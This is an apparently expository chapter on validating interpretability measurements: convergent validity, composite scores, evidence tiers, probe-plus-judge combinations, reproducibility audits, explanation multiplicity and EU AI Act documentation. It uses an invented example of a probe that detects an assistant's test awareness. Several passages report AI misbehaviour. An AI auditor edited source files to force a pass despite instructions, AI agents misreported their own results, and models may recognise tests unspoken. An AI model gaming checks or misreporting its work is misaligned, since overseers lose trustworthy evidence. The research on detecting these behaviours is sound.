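In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two properties, each by at least two methods, and comparing the correlations among all the measurements. Measurements of the same property by different methods should agree (convergent validity), and measurements of different properties should agree less (discriminant validity).

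Suppose the developer measures test awareness and the assistant's suspicion that a user intends harm, each with a probe and with a question asked in a separate run. The table below, whose numbers are invented, gives the correlations between these four measures across conversations, with each measure's reliability in parentheses.

| | Test, probe | Harm, probe | Test, question | Harm, question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
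| Test, probe | (0.90) | | | |
| Harm, probe | 0.65 | (0.88) | | |
| Test, question | 0.50 | 0.20 | (0.85) | |
| Harm, question | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.30 | (0.87) |

The two methods correlate at 0.50 on test awareness and 0.55 on harm. By the criteria that *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) takes from Campbell and Fiske, these figures should exceed every correlation between different properties, even when the same method measures both. They easily exceed the correlations across methods, which are 0.20 and 0.25. But the two probes correlate with each other at 0.65, so they share something besides the properties they are meant to measure, perhaps a sensitivity to the same vocabulary. Safety tests often contain harmful requests, but if a real link between the properties explained the 0.65, the two questions should also correlate strongly, and they correlate at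 only 0.30. A developer who calculated only the 0.50 correlation would have missed this problem.

Random error limits how high these correlations can go. Two measures cannot correlate more strongly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluation Metrics*). For the two measures of test awareness, that ceiling is √(0.90 × 0.85), or 0.87, so the observed correlation of 0.50 slightly understates how closely they are related.

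Xiao and colleagues applied the method to ratings of machine-written summaries. Three experts had scored summaries from 17 models for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Different experts' ratings of coherence correlated at 0.69 to 0.81. But the same expert's ratings of coherence and relevance correlated nearly as highly, at 0.65 to 0.71, so the experts may have been treating the two as one quality. An automated coherence score that used GPT-4 did worse, correlating less with the experts' ratings of coherence (0.65) than with their ratings of fluency and relevance (both 0.75).

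Convergent validity is usually easier to achieve than discriminant validity. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) reports 360 tests on personality traits of simulated users. Convergence was significant in 99 percent of them, but only 68 percent also met both discriminant criteria.

Circuit researchers have barely begun to make such tables. Mechanistic Validity has one for two methods, activation patching and weight analysis, and two circuits, the indirect-object circuit and one for comparing years. Only one of its six comparisons has a figure, an estimated overlap of 0.61 between the two methods' versions of the indirect-object circuit. Overlap is the number of components the versions share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If one method found 26 heads, another found 24, and 20 were common to both, the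 overlap would be 20/30, or 0.67. Without the other five comparisons, nobody can tell whether the methods agree about this circuit specifically or select the same heads for every task.

Low agreement between methods is also informative, because it may mean that one method is faulty, that both detect something real, or that the construct is too vague. *Design Principles* describes a case in which weight analysis and a form of patching selected almost entirely different components, and recommends publishing such a result instead of choosing the preferred method.

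### Composites of one property and of several

A composite measure is reflective if its parts all respond to the same thing, as several thermometers in a room respond to one temperature. The parts should correlate, so one that disagrees with the rest is suspect. A formative composite, such as a cost-of-living index, adds up parts that can move independently, like rent, food and transport. Low correlation between these parts is not a fault, but dropping one changes what the total means.

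CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, makes a similar distinction in its guidance on hospital and clinic measures. It expects the parts of a composite to be internally consistent if they describe one construct, but accepts that this may not apply if they describe distinct dimensions. Its example of a single construct is good diabetes care, which combines blood sugar, blood pressure, statin use, not smoking and daily aspirin where appropriate. That example is debatable, since a patient can give up smoking without taking a statin. The makers of a composite should state whether it is reflective or formative, which is a judgement about its purpose.

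CMS's *Measure Types* passes on advice from the National Quality Forum, a US standards body, about when to keep measures apart. Measures that produce several scores should stay separate or appear as a group. The parts of a composite should have consistent types of score, use consistent scales, and describe the same level, such as one practitioner or one hospital. Measurements of a model's internals often don't meet these conditions. For example, averaging a probe's AUROC of 0.96 with a safety test's flag rate of 0.06 gives 0.51, which has no meaning.

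The probe's flag rate, the assistant's answers and its written remarks could all reflect test awareness, so the developer could conceivably average them. But a null baseline, a causal test and a check across random seeds address different questions about the probe, so a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another.

A composite score also depends on how its parts are weighted. Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos (2018) note in *The problem with composite indicators* that different weights might give a hospital almost any rank. Equal weights are also a choice, and they may not give the parts equal influence, because a part whose scores vary widely dominates one whose scores barely vary. In an example from CMS, a hospital index weighted three parts equally, but reputation correlated most strongly with the total. Dividing each part's scores by their standard deviation before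 averaging reduces this problem.

Missing measures can also distort a composite score. In 2015, 87 percent of specialty hospitals received four or five stars in the US rating scheme, compared with 28 percent of all hospitals. Specialty hospitals reported fewer measures, and the scheme averaged whichever ones were available. Barclay and colleagues do not settle how much of the difference reflected quality. An interpretability team that averages whichever tests it managed to run creates the same uncertainty and can raise its score by leaving out the hardest test.

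Barclay and colleagues also cite simulations in which about 30 percent of US hospitals would change their star rating from one year to the next by chance alone. A composite therefore needs an error margin and a check on whether other reasonable weights would change the conclusion. McDonnell and colleagues judged that only 64 of the 325 papers gave comprehensive information on this kind of uncertainty.

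### What averaging can and cannot remove

Averaging is most useful when each proxy equals the truth plus its own random error. Let each error have variance σ², and let any two errors have correlation ρ. The sum of *k* errors has variance *k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)ρσ². Dividing by *k*² gives the error variance of the mean:

σ²[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] / *k*.

Averaging four proxies with independent errors (ρ = 0) leaves 25 percent of the error variance of a single proxy. If the errors correlate at 0.6, 70 percent remains, so the four proxies reduce the variance only about as much as 1.4 independent ones would. Adding more proxies helps little, because at least 60 percent remains no matter how many are averaged.

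In this formula, ρ is the correlation between the proxies' errors, not their scores. The scores of good proxies correlate anyway because they track the same property, so the developer can estimate ρ only on cases where the answer is known. It may well be high. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), some researchers train probes on reasoning in which the model mentions being tested. Such a probe is likely to share errors with a count of those mentions.

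Averaging several proxies does not reduce a bias they all share. If every proxy underestimates test awareness by five percentage points, so does their mean, however many there are. Adding more proxies only narrows the error margin around the wrong figure. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) acknowledges this risk in its own method, which used several language models to classify 186 claims from interpretability papers. Because the models had trained on overlapping text, the paper treats their agreement as a check on consistency, not validity.

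### Rules for combining proxies

Suppose two measurements are each scored from 0 to 1 on four checks. One scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the other scores 0.7 on all four.

| Rule | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | Four scores of 0.7 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.70 | Strong results hide a failure |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.70 | Strong results still hide part of a failure, and one zero makes the total zero |
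| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.70 | The noisiest check can decide the result |
| Learned combination | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights | It needs reliable labels and may fail on new data |
| One primary measure, the rest reported separately | The primary score, with the 0.1 visible | 0.7 for each | Somebody has to choose the right primary measure in advance |
| Ordered evidence tiers | A low tier if the failed check is essential | Depends on the pass marks | Assessors may disagree about the tier |

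The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four scores. It penalises uneven results but is hard to interpret, since 0.52 could come from one very low score among high ones or from four mediocre scores.

The minimum shows the failure, but it is biased downwards when scores are noisy. If all four true scores are 0.70 and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.10, the lowest of the four will average about 0.60. Adding a fifth check would lower that average further. All-or-none rules have the same weakness. A sound measurement that passes each of four independent checks 90 percent of the time passes all four only 66 percent of the time. CMS warns that one unreliable part can make an entire all-or-none score unreliable.

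A learned combination uses the weights that best predict a trusted outcome. CMS considers this suitable where such an outcome exists, but the weights can fit quirks of the training data. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a flexible model combined many activation features to detect answers altered in ways that bias an AI judge. It scored 0.926 AUROC on development data, compared with 0.883 for a simpler linear detector, but lost most of that lead on new subject areas.

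Reporting each proxy separately avoids these problems but lets researchers pick the most favourable result. If six independent proxies each have a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one gives a false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 percent. The chance is lower when the proxies correlate, but usually still above 5 percent. Researchers can correct for this by testing each proxy at a significance threshold of 0.05/6, or about 0.8 percent, though this makes real effects harder to detect. If they instead name one primary measure in advance, they can test it at 5 percent and treat the other five as supporting evidence.

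Checking the data repeatedly creates a similar problem. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) observes that interpretability researchers monitor results, adjust their test sets and search for counterexamples as they go. It proposes error margins that remain valid when researchers do this, whenever they stop.

### Evidence tiers and the weakest link

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* argues for ordered tiers instead of a score. A score of 0.73, for example, would imply precision that the evidence lacks. A score would also blur qualitative changes, such as going from one causal experiment to several independent lines of evidence that agree.

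| Tier | What the claim needs in addition to the tier below |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined construct, a falsifiable prediction and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Ablation that changes the behaviour more than ablating a random set of the same size |
| Mechanistically supported | Sufficiency, specificity, replication, and a reliable and calibrated metric |
| Triangulated | Agreement between methods with different assumptions, and success on new prompts or another model size |
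| Validated (within scope) | A complete account of every component and a confirmed new quantitative prediction |

A claim moves up only when it meets every condition of the next tier, and new evidence can move it down. Its tier depends on the weakest type of evidence, not the average. For example, if the measurement is unreliable, the claim stays at "Proposed" even if the causal experiments look impressive. Each verdict must state the strongest and weakest evidence, the main gap and the scope of the claim.

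The weakest-link rule is sound when every link is necessary. An unreliable metric undermines every experiment that uses it, so running more of them should not compensate. But the rule is wrong for methods that can substitute for one another. *Verdicts* accepts this when it describes a "Triangulated" claim as one that should survive the failure of any single method. A sensible version of the rule would take the minimum across separate questions, such as reliability and specificity, but let several instruments support each other on the same question.

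Mechanistic Validity does not apply its rule consistently. Its case study rates the indirect-object circuit as "Causally suggestive, approaching Mechanistically supported", although *Verdicts* allows no position between tiers. The case study also records that nobody has reported the reliability of the circuit's 87 percent faithfulness score. The rule needs to specify whether missing evidence counts as a failure or only as a gap. If it counts as a failure, the circuit belongs at "Proposed". If it counts only as a gap, a team could protect its rating by not running the test.

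The order of the tiers is not settled either. *The Five Validity Types* places "Triangulated" below "Mechanistically supported", while *Verdicts* places it above. *The Five Validity Types* also says that no published interpretability paper has reached "Validated", but *Verdicts* lists an analysis of modular addition in a small network as an example of that tier.

Even with a settled scheme, the grades would depend on who applied it. *Verdicts* cites GRADE, a medical system for grading evidence, as a model. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, had pairs of experienced reviewers grade the same evidence independently. For overall quality, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.44 in one review and 0.18 in another. In a third review, where the researchers could not calculate kappa, the pair agreed 58 percent of the time. The study is small, but it shows that tiers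 do not remove disagreement. Tiers also have sharp boundaries, so two nearly identical results can fall into different ones.

Under this scheme, a probe that detected test awareness perfectly would stay in the "Proposed" tier without causal evidence, even though the developer needs only detection for the release decision. The tier label is therefore useful mainly for claims about what a component computes, while the written statement of strengths, gaps and scope is useful for any measurement.

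### Joining a probe with other evidence

The best reason to combine proxies is that they make different mistakes. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tests this on chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The reasoning is unfaithful if the written steps did not produce the answer. GPT-4o-mini judged about 1,300 human-labelled examples from their text. Its AUROC was 0.830 when the answer was correct but only 0.679 when it was incorrect.

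Angdembay and colleagues also trained linear probes on two open models. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe detected unfaithful reasoning behind incorrect answers, with an AUROC of about 0.67. In Qwen-2.5-7B, only the probe for correct answers worked, with an AUROC of about 0.70. Probes trained on one kind of answer did not work on the other, which led the researchers to conclude that there is "no single-probe shortcut". Some samples were too small to rule out a shared signal. For instance, Llama's correct answers included only 26 unfaithful examples.

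On 144 incorrect answers from Llama, the judge had an AUROC of 0.599 and the probe 0.656. The scores they gave to individual answers were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Angdembay and colleagues standardised the two scores and averaged them, which raised the AUROC to 0.699. This is close to the 0.68 expected from combining two independent signals of this strength, if the scores are normally distributed with equal spread. A learned combination reached only 0.666, probably because 144 cases are too few to choose weights well.

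The gain over the judge alone was significant, with a 95 percent interval from 0.02 to 0.19. The gain over the probe alone was only 0.043, and Angdembay and colleagues give no interval for it. The probe also scored 0.536 on the 48 cases where the judge's scores were least decisive, and a second measurement would help most in those cases. This is modest evidence from one model and one judge.

The same study shows why researchers should validate each component before adding it to a composite. A standard metric removes steps from the reasoning and measures how much the answer changes, assuming that a larger change means more faithful reasoning. Its AUROC against the human labels was 0.349, so it tended to rank unfaithful reasoning above faithful reasoning. Adding it to a composite in the intended direction would usually have made the composite worse. Another signal correlated with this metric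 at 0.87 but was no better than chance against the labels, so two proxies can correlate strongly even when neither is valid.

Results from other comparisons are also mixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026) lists several tasks on which probes did at least as well as monitors that see only text, but notes that tools using internals did not help the auditing agent in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests.

Measures can also work in sequence. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes systems in which a lightweight probe selects conversations for a more resource-intensive review. Suppose the probe catches 80 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of other conversations, while the reviewer catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 5 percent. If their errors are independent, requiring a flag from both catches 72 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of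 other conversations. Accepting a flag from either catches 98 percent but wrongly flags 14.5 percent, and the reviewer must read everything the probe did not flag. The right choice depends on whether a missed case or a false alarm does more harm.

### When a score becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with two scores for explanations that highlight the words behind a model's decision. Comprehensiveness is the model's confidence on the full text minus its confidence without the highlighted words. Sufficiency is its confidence on the highlighted words alone minus its confidence on the full text. If a model is 70 percent confident that a film review is positive, and 40 percent confident without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness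 is 0.3.

Texts with words missing are easy to recognise, so Hsia and colleagues could train a detector to distinguish full texts, highlighted words alone and leftover words. They wrapped this detector around the original model. On full texts, the wrapper returned the model's usual answer. It assigned that answer almost no confidence on leftover words and complete confidence on highlighted words.

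The wrapper raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for one highlighting method on film reviews. The model's accuracy and the explanations for ordinary reviews did not change. Even randomly highlighted words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, while the best real method scored 0.38 without it.

Reporting two scores didn't protect against inflation, because both relied on incomplete texts and the same trick raised both. Their sum, which cannot exceed 1, rose from 0.07 to 0.80 for the same highlighting method. A second measure guards against optimisation only if it has a different weakness. Hsia and colleagues set out to inflate the scores, so their result shows that this is possible but not how often it happens.

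Optimisation can also be unintentional. Suppose the developer writes ten versions of the safety test, each with 400 conversations, and keeps the version with the lowest flag rate. If the probe's true flag rate is 12 percent for every version, the lowest observed rate will average about 9.5 percent, so selection alone would bring the result below the 10 percent limit. If the developer also rewrites conversations that the probe flags, the revised test may lack the layout or vocabulary that the probe detects, while the assistant still recognises it as a test.

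The developer can remedy the selection problem by measuring the chosen version again on new conversations. For the rewriting problem, the developer needs a measure that was not used in the rewriting.

### A reporting rule for the test-awareness probe

The developer should choose one primary measure and write down this rule before running the final safety test: a poor result on any other measure can block release, but a good one cannot make up for a failure on the primary measure.

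| Measure | Role | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Null baselines, known cases and rewritten prompts | Conditions | If the probe fails any of them, there is no primary result and no release |
| Probe's flag rate divided by the share of recognised tests it catches | Primary | Release requires less than 10 percent |
| Assistant's answers in separate runs | Can block release | Blocks if the assistant calls 10 percent or more of the conversations tests |
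| Mentions of a test in the assistant's reasoning | Can block release | Blocks at 10 percent or more, while a low rate counts for nothing |
| Refitted probes from other halves of the data and neighbouring layers | Can block release | Blocks if any version that passes the conditions gives 10 percent or more |

A model's written mention of being tested is evidence that it recognised the test, but a model can also recognise a test without saying so. The developer should collect the assistant's answers only after the safety test is final, so that nobody can adjust the test to improve them.

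Suppose the probe catches 80 percent of recognised tests on the claim sheet's new prompts. It flagged 24 of the 400 conversations (6 percent), which would imply that the assistant recognised about 30 (7.5 percent) as tests. If the assistant had recognised 40 (10 percent), the probe would flag 24 or fewer only about 0.3 percent of the time, so chance is unlikely to have hidden a rate that high. The calculation assumes that the probe catches the same share of cases in these conversations as it did on the new prompts, and the developer should report that assumption next to the figure.

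Release requires a pass on every measure, so adding measures cannot make a mistaken release more likely, but it does make needless delay more likely. If each of the three blocking measures independently blocks 5 percent of sound tests, about 14 percent of sound tests will fail. For this developer, a delay of some months is less serious than a mistaken release.

Now suppose the assistant, when asked, says 20 percent of the conversations are tests, and mentions a test in 1 percent of them. The average of 7.5, 20 and 1 is 9.5 percent, so a composite would permit release, but the 20 percent blocks it under the developer's rule. That figure is too high if the question itself made the assistant suspicious, which the developer can check by asking the same question about ordinary user conversations. If the assistant also calls about 20 percent of those tests, its answers cannot distinguish tests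 from ordinary use, and the developer needs a better question and a new set of conversations before deciding.

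## Making a measurement that others can audit

Everything in the test-awareness example so far comes from a developer that wants to release its assistant. An outside analyst could check the work in three ways, each more demanding than the last. The first is to read the documents and see whether the claim, thresholds and reported figures are consistent. The second, which requires the code, data and model, is to rerun the computation and see whether the probe again flags 24 of the 400 conversations. The third is to investigate the same question with different but defensible choices of layer, prompts and cut-off, and see whether the conclusion still holds.

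A study can pass one of these checks and fail the next. Getting 24 again on a rerun confirms that the code produces the reported figure, but the rerun repeats any questionable choices the developer made.

### Two accounts of one mechanism

Lan and colleagues begin their case for auditing with small networks that learned group operations, such as combining two shuffles of a deck into a single shuffle. Two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, gave contradictory accounts of how the networks do this. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) then brought both accounts into one framework. Both were partly right, but the two teams' experimental methods differed too much to compare their results directly. Rerunning either team's code would probably have reproduced that team's answer.

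Lan and colleagues think corrections like this come too slowly and many never reach the people who need them. One of their examples is a forum comment about the indirect-object circuit, which someone who read only the original paper would miss. A researcher had retested the circuit with causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that a hypothesis treats as interchangeable. The test recovered only fractions of the original logit difference, so the circuit held up less well than its faithfulness score had suggested.

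Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results, criticisms and unfinished experiments at any time. Users could also propose a guideline, such as a test that every circuit study should run, and debate it with evidence. Professional auditors could consult these debates. Lan and colleagues answer the objection that the field is too young for standards by saying that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision.

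The platform would also link each claim to the plots, experiments and assumptions behind it, rather than to a whole paper. If an assumption proved false, the platform would mark the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alert anyone following them. In the running example, the estimate that the assistant recognised 7.5 percent of the conversations as tests depends on the probe's catch rate, which depends on the assistant's answers in separate runs. If someone found those answers unreliable, the links would show that both figures needed recalculating.

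The platform is still a proposal, and it would need many researchers to do unglamorous checking. Lan and colleagues suggest public portfolios of reviews as an incentive, but they have not tested this.

They also warn that passing a checklist can create a "false sense of rigor". In their invented example, auditors examine a study of a model that flags possible heart attacks from short descriptions of patients. The prompts are sound, the baselines are in place, and the auditors reproduce the main plots on new data. The study still fails because it measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent".

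A small calculation shows how that metric can mislead. Suppose the model gives "urgent" a logit of 1, "non-urgent" a logit of 2, and one irrelevant word a logit of 3. The probability of "urgent" is *e*¹ / (*e*¹ + *e*² + *e*³), or 9 percent. If patching a component lowers the irrelevant word's logit to 0, that probability rises to 24 percent. But the logit for "non-urgent" is still 1 higher than the logit for "urgent", so the patch hasn't favoured either label. The study would have passed a checklist that covered only whether the authors used patching and reproduced their plots.

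Lan and colleagues built a simple tool that uses a language model to check a written explanation for evidence of ten good practices. An example explanation of an indirect-object circuit met eight of them but lacked tests of other seeds and of ties during pruning. The tool checks only the text, so it could give credit for an experiment that the code never ran.

### Running the code

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, measured how much running a study's code helps an evaluator. They built MechEvalAgent, an AI system that compares a study's report with its code, runs the code, and tries to replicate the study without seeing the report. It also tests whether the findings hold for new data or another model. They tried it on 30 interpretability projects, 10 written by people and 20 produced by AI agents. Half of the AI-produced projects replicated known results,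 and the other half investigated open questions.

One human expert per project answered the same yes-or-no questions as the system, taking 2.2 hours on average. The system agreed with the experts more than 80 percent of the time in every category. It found 67 of the 87 failures the experts found, and 51 that they missed. Two restricted versions, one that saw only the report and one that could read the code but not run it, agreed with the experts only about 45 percent of the time. Both were too quick to fail projects, so their low agreement reflects false alarms as well as missed faults.

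In one replication, an AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit that predicts acronyms, but the rerun gave 0.72. The agent's code had used only the first 20 examples, and its report did not mention this. The human expert had noticed nothing wrong. Another report concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that retained −4.2 percent of the model's performance. In a repository written by people, the code for two of the paper's experiments was missing.

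The experts caught 20 failures that the system missed. In one case, a report gave a neuron's effect as +0.13 across a set of tasks, but the figure came from the translation task alone.

Some of the results make the projects look worse, or the system look better, than they are. More than 90 percent of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, but that category includes needlessly repeated code as well as missing files. The system had three attempts at each project, and Bai and colleagues recorded a failure if any attempt found one, so some of the 51 extra failures may be false alarms. The three experts who rated the system's findings above 4.7 out of 5 were among the paper's authors, and outsiders might have given lower ratings.

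In early runs, the system sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, even though it had been told not to. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files and monitored them for changes. Anyone using an AI auditor should likewise give it a copy of the files and no access to the originals.

### How often a defensible choice changes the conclusion

Rerunning a study's code does not show what a different analyst would have concluded. Ajay Pravin Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* estimates this for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small by varying seven choices in circuit analysis, with every option taken from a published implementation. The choices are the search objective (six working options), the metric (four), the size threshold (three), the prompt variant (two), the random seed (five), the ablation method (seven) and the type of altered prompt (four). Altered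 prompts matter for only five of the ablation methods, so the last two choices give 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations, and all seven choices together give 15,840 specifications.

A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread, such as "early layers, distributed". Mahale then calculated the flip rate, which is the probability that two specifications drawn at random give different statements:

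*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)].

*N* is the number of specifications, *n* is the number that give a particular statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. Suppose that, of ten specifications, five give one statement, three give a second and two give a third. The sum is 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28, and *N*(*N* − 1) is 90, so *F* is 1 − 28/90, or 0.69. Two analysts would disagree more than two-thirds of the time, even though half of the specifications give the same statement.

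Mahale also proposes a rule for when a claim is stable enough to file with a regulator. The most common statement's share must be at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerated level of disagreement. Even the most lenient tolerance in the study, 20 percent, requires a share of at least 80 percent, so the example above would fail with its share of 50 percent.

Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a claim, and the flip rate among them was 73.2 percent. With nine statements in use, the highest possible rate was about 89 percent. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", made up 41.1 percent of the claims. The second most common, at 28.5 percent, attributed the same behaviour to a sparse circuit in the late layers.

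Agreeing on any single choice would not have solved the problem. The table gives the flip rate among specifications that agree on one choice.

| Choice that analysts standardise | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Altered prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

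Circuit size matters more than any of these, although it results from the analyst's choices. Among circuits with the same number of edges (connections), the flip rate was 27.5 percent. Removing size from the statement as well lowered it only to 27.1 percent. The 27.5 percent is an average across sizes. For each size up to 2,000 edges, the rate was between 34 and 58 percent. At 5,000 and 10,000 edges it was zero, because all of those circuits led to the same statement.

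Mahale also compared the discovered circuits with random ones. At equal size, the discovered circuits were steadier, with a flip rate of 27.5 percent compared with 42.3 percent. Without matching for size, the random circuits looked steadier (67.7 percent), but only because large random circuits touch every component and so always give the same statement. The same problem affects the matched comparison from 500 to 2,000 edges, but the discovered circuits were steadier at each of the five smaller sizes, from 10 to 200 edges. Circuit discovery therefore finds something about the model, but not enough to determine which statement an analyst would file.

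The disagreement between circuits would matter less if they performed the same computation, so Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 overall and below 0.05 at every size, which is evidence that the circuits perform different computations.

A stronger criticism is that a third of the claims came from the smallest circuits, which had only ten edges and got about 51 percent of the prompts right, little better than guessing between two names. An analyst who required a circuit to perform the task on its own would have rejected these circuits, so the specifications in the grid are not all equally defensible.

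In 52.3 percent of the specifications, no circuit met the threshold, so they produced no claim. This removed 0.3 percent of the specifications using the comprehensiveness metric and 78 percent of those using sufficiency, so comprehensiveness accounts for 52 percent of the surviving specifications, compared with 25 percent in the original design. The flip rate also gives every surviving specification equal weight, whereas analysts tend to use the same defaults and would probably agree more often. Mahale calls the rate a lower bound because the grid omits some defensible methods, but this does not follow, since those methods might favour the most common statement.

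The study has one author and covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. The exact figure of 73.2 percent may therefore not carry over to other models. The method is still useful to anyone who can list the reasonable alternatives to their own analysis.

The filing rule also needs to exclude vague claims. "The model uses some of its attention heads" would be true under almost any specification, so it would pass at any tolerance while conveying almost nothing. A claim should therefore have to be falsifiable as well as stable, and random circuits should not support it as often as the circuit under study does.

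### What EU law asks for

Mahale presents the flip rate as a test of evidence for the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to draw up technical documentation. *Annex IV*, in the European Commission's online text, lists what the documentation must contain. Four of its points could involve an internals measurement:

- Point 2(b) covers the design specifications, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and the reasons for them.
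- Point 2(e) covers an assessment of the human oversight measures the system needs, including technical measures that help deployers interpret its outputs.
- Point 2(g) covers testing and validation, including the data, the metrics, and test logs and reports that the people responsible have dated and signed.
- Point 3 covers the system's capabilities, limitations and foreseeable risks, and the oversight measures in place.

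None of these points mentions circuits, probes or activations. Mahale reads the documentation duty as requiring an account of how the system reaches its decisions, and calls mechanistic interpretability the obvious source for one. That reading is possible, but "general logic" appears among the design specifications, so a provider might satisfy that requirement by describing the architecture, the training objective and the main design choices. Point 2(g) is more clearly connected to measurements of internals. If a provider used a probe to validate a high-risk system, the logs and signed reports would presumably have to cover the probe's tests.

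*Article 86*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives individuals a separate right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer, the organisation using a high-risk system. The explanations must cover the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Some systems and uses are exempt, and the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

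An explanation of the system's role in a decision does not have to describe its internal mechanism. Mahale's statement for affected people names the part of the input that mattered most, which is closer to what someone refused a loan might want to know. Even in the statement's simplest form, which allowed only two possible answers, the answer flipped on 39.5 percent of pairs.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 without changing Annex IV or Article 86. It postpones the duty to produce the documentation until 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and until 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product-safety law. It also lets smaller companies use a simplified form for the documentation. The postponement does not cover the chapter containing Article 86, but the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules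 for classifying those are also postponed.

### An audit record for the test-awareness probe

The developer's record should let an outside analyst attempt all three kinds of check. It can identify the exact version of each file by its hash, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if the file changes. The details below continue the invented example.

| Entry | What the developer records |
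|---|---|
| Model | Hashes of the weights and tokenizer, the system prompt, and the software and hardware used |
| Data | The 1,000 training prompts, the 600 new prompts from the claim sheet and the 400 conversations, with their sources and labels |
| Code and outputs | The code, seeds, saved direction and cut-off, and the score for every prompt |
| Specifications tried | All 24 versions of the probe, from four halves of the training data, three neighbouring layers and two cut-off rules, with the result of each |
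| Thresholds | The claim sheet, lodged with an outside party on 2 March, a week before anyone wrote the new prompts |
| Failures | Crashed runs, excluded prompts, failed checks, abandoned versions of the safety test, and every change of plan |
| Rule for combining proxies | The 10 percent limit on the primary measure and the list of measures that can block release, dated before the final safety test |
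| Links from claims to evidence | The file that supports each statement in the release report |

The developer should file the claim sheet with someone else because the owner of a private repository can alter its dates. Even then, the developer could file several different claim sheets and later reveal the most convenient one.

Mahale's study has good examples of how to record failures. One of the seven planned search objectives crashed in all 220 of its runs because of an error in the software library. Mahale reported the crashes and did not repair the code, since the library was part of what the study was testing. A separate log dates each departure from the plan and notes whether Mahale made it before or after seeing the affected result. Outsiders can also recalculate the headline figures from the raw results, using a script that doesn't need a graphics processor.

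The analyst can use the list of specifications to calculate a flip rate for the release decision. Suppose the share of recognised tests is below 10 percent in 22 of the 24 versions and 10 percent or more in the other two. The most common conclusion then holds in 92 percent of versions, which satisfies Mahale's rule at a tolerance of 10 percent. The flip rate is 1 − (22 × 21 + 2 × 1) / (24 × 23), or 0.16. The developer's own rule is stricter, because any version that passes the earlier checks can block release.

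A complete list also deters the developer from reporting only the most favourable version, though an analyst cannot easily tell whether the list is complete. Automatic logging of every run would help, as long as the researchers cannot delete entries.

### Checking without weights or activations

Many developers do not let outsiders inspect their models' internals, but an analyst who has only the written report can still check the arithmetic, compare dates, and ask whether the test could have failed. For example, anyone with the formula in Chanin's audit of SAE metrics could find that two of the audit's published multipliers are wrong.

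If the developer also releases the prompts, labels and individual scores, the analyst can check much more without access to the model. They can recalculate the AUROC and flag rates, look for training prompts that reappear in the test data, and apply the rule for combining proxies. They can also test whether a classifier trained on the prompt text alone does as well as the probe.

Anyone who can use the assistant through an ordinary interface can run behavioural checks, such as asking it in separate runs whether a conversation is a test. But the answers may vary even when the question stays the same. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) used language models on shared servers to judge solutions to arithmetic problems. When they repeated the judgements in the same session, the rankings typically correlated at 0.40, below the 0.90 their plan required. When they sent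 identical requests on two consecutive days in another test, agreement was 0.78, below the required 0.99. They found no fault in their logs. Every request had arrived, and the recorded metadata had not changed.

In a follow-up, requests repeated on the same day agreed about as well as those repeated on different days (0.805 and 0.800), so time was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. The solutions were often nearly tied, which made these tasks unusually hard to rank consistently, and the study did not examine models' internals. Outside analysts still need to repeat identical requests to learn how much the answers normally vary, because a different answer on a rerun may be noise. A model's name or metadata also does not prove that they are testing the version in the audit record.

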